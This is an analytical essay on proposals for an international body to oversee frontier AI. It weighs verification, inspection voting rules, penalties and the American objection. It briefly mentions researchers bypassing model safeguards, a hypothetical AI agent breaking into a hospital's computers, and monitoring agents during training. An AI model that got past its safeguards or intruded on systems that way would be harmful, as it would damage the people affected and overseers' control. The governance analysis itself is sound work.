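In September 2026, twenty governments asked the UN's members to consider creating an international institution for AI. Researchers had already designed several such institutions. For a country without a frontier developer, the designs differ mainly in whether that country would have a say in decisions and in what the institution could do if the American government objected.

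### What governments have endorsed

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The version on the Finnish president's website lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as signatories. Some reports counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

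The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

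That comparison overstates what the governments have agreed to. They have not created an agency, set any thresholds or made testing compulsory (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories therefore had little direct influence over frontier developers, though the Commission has powers under the AI Act and the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's machines. The best records of chip production are in Taiwan and South Korea, and neither signed. Taiwan is not a UN member, but that need not exclude it, since the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under a special arrangement involving the United States. Beijing would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for chips.

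ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that Britain and France may have stayed out because each wanted to lead its own initiative. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken the agreement. China might also doubt that Britain is neutral, because British testers lost early access to American models for weeks at the White House's request.

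France called a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advised the council to start with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Governments could probably agree on such a ban quickly, but checking compliance would be much harder than for a limit on large training runs, because a few chips in a laboratory may be enough to break the ban.

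On 9 November France published its own declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Governments and companies promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Global News reported that they also agreed to share more information and set up "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. A public collection of risk assessments in a standard format would let outsiders compare models, but it would omit sensitive information.

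Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral signed the Paris Call but not the September statement. Press reports name only some of the Call's signatories, and they do not mention the American, Chinese or British governments, Google, Meta or xAI.

The declaration is not binding. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. His prediction may be too pessimistic for incident reports, since OpenAI supports mandatory reporting, but an early warning system would still need set rules for where to send reports and by when.

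### The American objection and the talks with China

Trump has rejected worldwide regulation of AI, and an American official could make a reasonable case against a new agency. The countries that signed the September statement would lose little from a limit on frontier training, because it would affect almost none of their companies. American companies would bear most of the burden, and their secrets would be at risk. China might also cheat more easily than the United States, since American employees and journalists are freer to expose a violation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who support strict limits, concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their plan would give up the American lead and that verification might leak sensitive information.

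The objection is strong against binding limits and intrusive inspections but weak against an exchange of incident reports, which puts little burden on a developer. The United States has accepted a version of such an exchange with China, its main rival. On 20 September, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Later that week, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. China calls the dialogue the China–US AI dialogue.

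Other governments are not part of that channel. If an American or Chinese AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Kenya, the Kenyan government would learn of the break-in only if the developer or one of the two governments chose to disclose it.

### National rules instead of an agency

Some critics think governments should use the laws they already have. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce European legislation and existing laws against hacking, with penalties that include prison for executives and fines in the billions.

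Others want new national institutions. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with defined emergency powers and a route to mutual recognition with allies. His main example is the American order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June. Public access to one of them, Fable 5, returned after 18 days. The order followed a report by Amazon's researchers that they could bypass the models' safeguards, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked this. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A permanent agency with its own testers could have repeated Amazon's test before Anthropic had to switch off the models, and a European government could have asked the agency for the result.

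National rules would be a good way to handle incidents. If a dozen countries passed laws with the same deadline and the same form, companies would send the same report to each of them, and nobody would need to found an international body first. But national rules leave a developer's home government unsupervised. They are little help to Britain or Japan if the US government wants to conceal a training run, and the US government would not accept a Chinese regulator's word about a Chinese developer.

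### The main designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an international agency that would grow out of the network of safety institutes. The institutes would first run tests, then develop common safeguards through AI summits, and later check compliance and try out data centre inspections. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would certify that the regulation met the common standard. Countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

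Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies, at heavily guarded sites. Allied officials would then have access from inside the project, but they would still depend on American goodwill, as British scientists did before the United States cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. He also assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous numbers of chips, and accepts that his plans would make less sense if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, changed this.

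Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to halt progress towards AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks. Their agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations. A council of the United States and China would govern the agreement and could later admit other powerful countries. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification.

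An AI treaty would have to create a new inspectorate. *Article III* of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could give work to the IAEA because the agency had already existed for more than a decade.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving much of the monitoring to the existing AI safety institutes. For AI development above a compute threshold, the institutes would oversee audits of the developer's models, information security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes have useful staff and methods, but this would turn them from testers into regulators. An order from the network of institutes to stop a training run in California would need an American law to authorize it.

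Two other proposals do not involve regulating developers in other countries. Researchers at Oxford have a plan for "bridge powers" to build advanced AI together. These are countries with strong science and industry but no leading frontier developer. In 2024, Philip Zelikow and colleagues proposed that the United States and its allies jointly assess what hostile states or criminals could do with the best models, and prepare defences.

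The entries in the last column below are inferences from each design.

| Design | Who decides | What a violator faces | If the United States stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | The agency, by certifying each country's regulation | No imports of advanced chips | The chip ban loses most of its force, because American companies design most of the chips |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | A council of the United States and China | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | China has no reason to accept the limits |
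| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | A network of safety institutes | An order to pause development | The order cannot reach most frontier developers |
| Oxford's bridge powers | The governments that share the project | Whatever rules they set for themselves | The project can go ahead, but its members learn nothing about OpenAI |
| Zelikow's allied group | The United States and its allies | No penalty, since members only prepare defences | The allies lose their main source of information |
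| Rasser's review agency | The American government | Remedies under American law | Allies can create their own agencies but have no American findings to recognise |

Only the bridge powers' project could go ahead largely unchanged if the United States refused to cooperate, but it does the least to monitor existing developers. It might help indirectly, because people who have trained a frontier model would make better inspectors, and a country with its own model would have something to offer in a reciprocal arrangement.

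A monitoring body could check how a company works instead of capping its compute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. These checks would cover what chip counts miss, such as whether a developer monitors its agents during training, but they would give inspectors access to more of the company's records.

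### Who inspects and who keeps the data

Under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, the United States and China would each verify compliance itself, alongside the common technical body. Each would trust its own inspectors more than it would trust an international team, but the two governments would then hold much of the most important evidence.

Belfield's plan leaves more of the detailed work to national regulators. Auditors of large data centres might receive anonymised reports on how heavily the chips are used. In one method, the auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor does not learn what it is computing. The international agency would need to check some of these records itself, or it would rely on the home regulator as completely as foreign aviation authorities relied on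 the FAA over the 737 MAX.

*AI needs trust*, an article published in September by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes drawing verifiers from countries without frontier developers. Such countries have no company to protect and no advanced programme that could use a rival's secrets. Its author has Australia in mind, which hosts 21 stations of the nuclear test-ban monitoring network, the third most of any country. Australia also has an office in Canberra that handles its nuclear and chemical inspection duties, and 160 data centres where researchers could test power meters and other devices.

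A country is not neutral just because it has no frontier AI developer. Australia could pass secrets to Washington, and the Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing is unlikely to trust Australia as much as Washington does. The best an agency can get may be inspectors from a country that both governments distrust a little, paired with inspectors from another country. Expertise is also scarce. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years and no mandate for verification. The Lowy Institute suggests that Canberra fund research and voluntary trials now, which is sensible whether or not governments sign a treaty.

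An agency would depend less on neutrality if it left raw logs and weights on the developer's premises and held only the chip register, the hashes and its findings. But it would then lose access to the logs if the host expelled it, so inspectors would have to finish their analysis before leaving.

### One suspected training run under three rules

Suppose an agency has twelve members, including the United States. Britain and Japan suspect that an American developer is training a model above an agreed limit at an unregistered site. They have satellite pictures of new cooling equipment and a tip about a shipment of chips. The American government replies that the site only serves customers. The agency must decide whether to send inspectors.

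| Rule | Who can block the inspection | Who can abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any member, including the United States | A member that demands favours for its consent |
| Two-thirds majority (8 of 12) | Any five members | Any eight members with a grudge or a commercial interest |
| Automatic inspection on request | Nobody, on paper | Any single member |

A unanimity rule lets an accused government block any decision against it. Even if the other members excluded its vote, as European governments did when they suspended Yugoslavia from the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe in 1992, the United States could block a decision with the support of only one of the other eleven members. It has defence treaties with many of the likely members. The rule's one advantage is that nobody could dismiss a unanimous request as a political attack.

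Countries can sometimes get around a veto. In 1996 India blocked the text of the nuclear test-ban treaty in a negotiating conference that worked by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This rescued the treaty, as the Lowy Institute says, but India could still refuse to join.

The test-ban treaty uses a majority rule. Once it is in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council will have to approve an inspection within 96 hours of a request. In the twelve-member agency, Britain and Japan would need six more votes from the nine members besides themselves and the United States. If each of the nine independently has a 70 per cent chance of voting yes, the request succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. If American pressure lowers that chance to 50 per cent, the request succeeds about 25 per cent of the time on the same evidence.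 A home government can therefore protect a developer quite well without a veto, by making a few members worry about trade or defence.

A majority can also abuse its power to order inspections. Eight governments without developers could order repeated inspections of OpenAI to slow the company down or learn its methods, with no burden on their own industries. The American objection to being outvoted is therefore fair. Giving countries with developers a separate veto would address this objection but bring back the problem with unanimity.

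Automatic inspections go ahead without a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused may not vote. If the twelve-member agency copied these rules, stopping the inspection would take nine votes. All nine members other than Britain, Japan and the United States would have to oppose it, since those three could not vote.

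Letting any one member trigger an inspection risks too many inspections. If each of twelve members independently has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given period, an innocent developer would face an inspection in 46 per cent of periods. Requiring two members to request an inspection together cuts this to about 12 per cent. Britain and Japan would still get their inspection, but they would have to show that their suspicions came from different sources, which a confidential technical staff could check. Two close allies could still collude, so an agency might also charge them for the visit if it found their request abusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its council to consider such a charge.

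Governments left challenge inspections unused for decades, so underuse is at least as real a danger as overuse. An accuser may fear retaliation, the exposure of its sources or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites would help because they do not require an accusation.

Automatic inspection at the request of two members seems the best of these rules for deciding on a visit, combined with a requirement for a large majority to declare a violation. A mistaken visit would disrupt the developer's work for some days, provided that managed access protects its secrets, whereas a mistaken finding could lose it much of its business. Inspectors should publish the facts they established, such as the number of chips, before the members vote on whether those facts amount to a violation. Members could still vote to excuse an ally, but the facts would already be public.

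### Penalties and withdrawal

Inspectors cannot enter an American data centre if the American government refuses them access, whatever voting rule the monitoring body uses. But an agreement can discourage governments from refusing by treating the refusal itself as a violation, so that members don't have to prove what is inside the data centre.

Someone then has to impose the penalty. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. If an AI agency did the same, the two countries with nearly all the frontier developers could each block any penalty against their own companies. Members would do better to agree beforehand on measures that each can take alone. After a refusal, they could suspend their ministries' use of the developer's models, and the European Commission could investigate the developer under the AI Act. Those measures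 hurt the company more than the government shielding it, but the company can lobby its government to give way.

Withholding chips would penalize some countries more than others. A small country that lost access to Nvidia's chips could not easily replace them. China would lose less, because it makes its own chips and American export controls already restrict what it can buy. The United States imports most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, but Taiwan relies on American weapons and is very unlikely to stop shipments at an agency's request.

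Scher and colleagues propose that governments "disrupt" a forbidden project if sanctions fail. A coalition of the United States and China might be able to do that to a third country. If either tried it against the other, it would risk war between nuclear powers, so the practical penalty for cheating by one of them would be that the other stopped complying too.

For the same reason, a binding limit would collapse if the United States withdrew. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China would have little reason to keep a limit once its main competitor had dropped it. If the United States and China agreed to a limit that was not enforced elsewhere, a developer in another country might catch up after a couple of years.

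An agency with more modest tasks could keep working if the United States left. Its remaining members could exchange incident reports, test any model sold in their countries and buy satellite images. American companies might keep sending them reports to protect their foreign sales, unless the US government forbade it.

The members can also limit the damage of a withdrawal in advance. A notice period of several months would give inspectors time to count the chips a last time and collect hashes of the newest models. If the agency kept its register and hashes after the withdrawal, and the United States later rejoined, inspectors could compare the old records with what they found and ask the developers to explain any differences.
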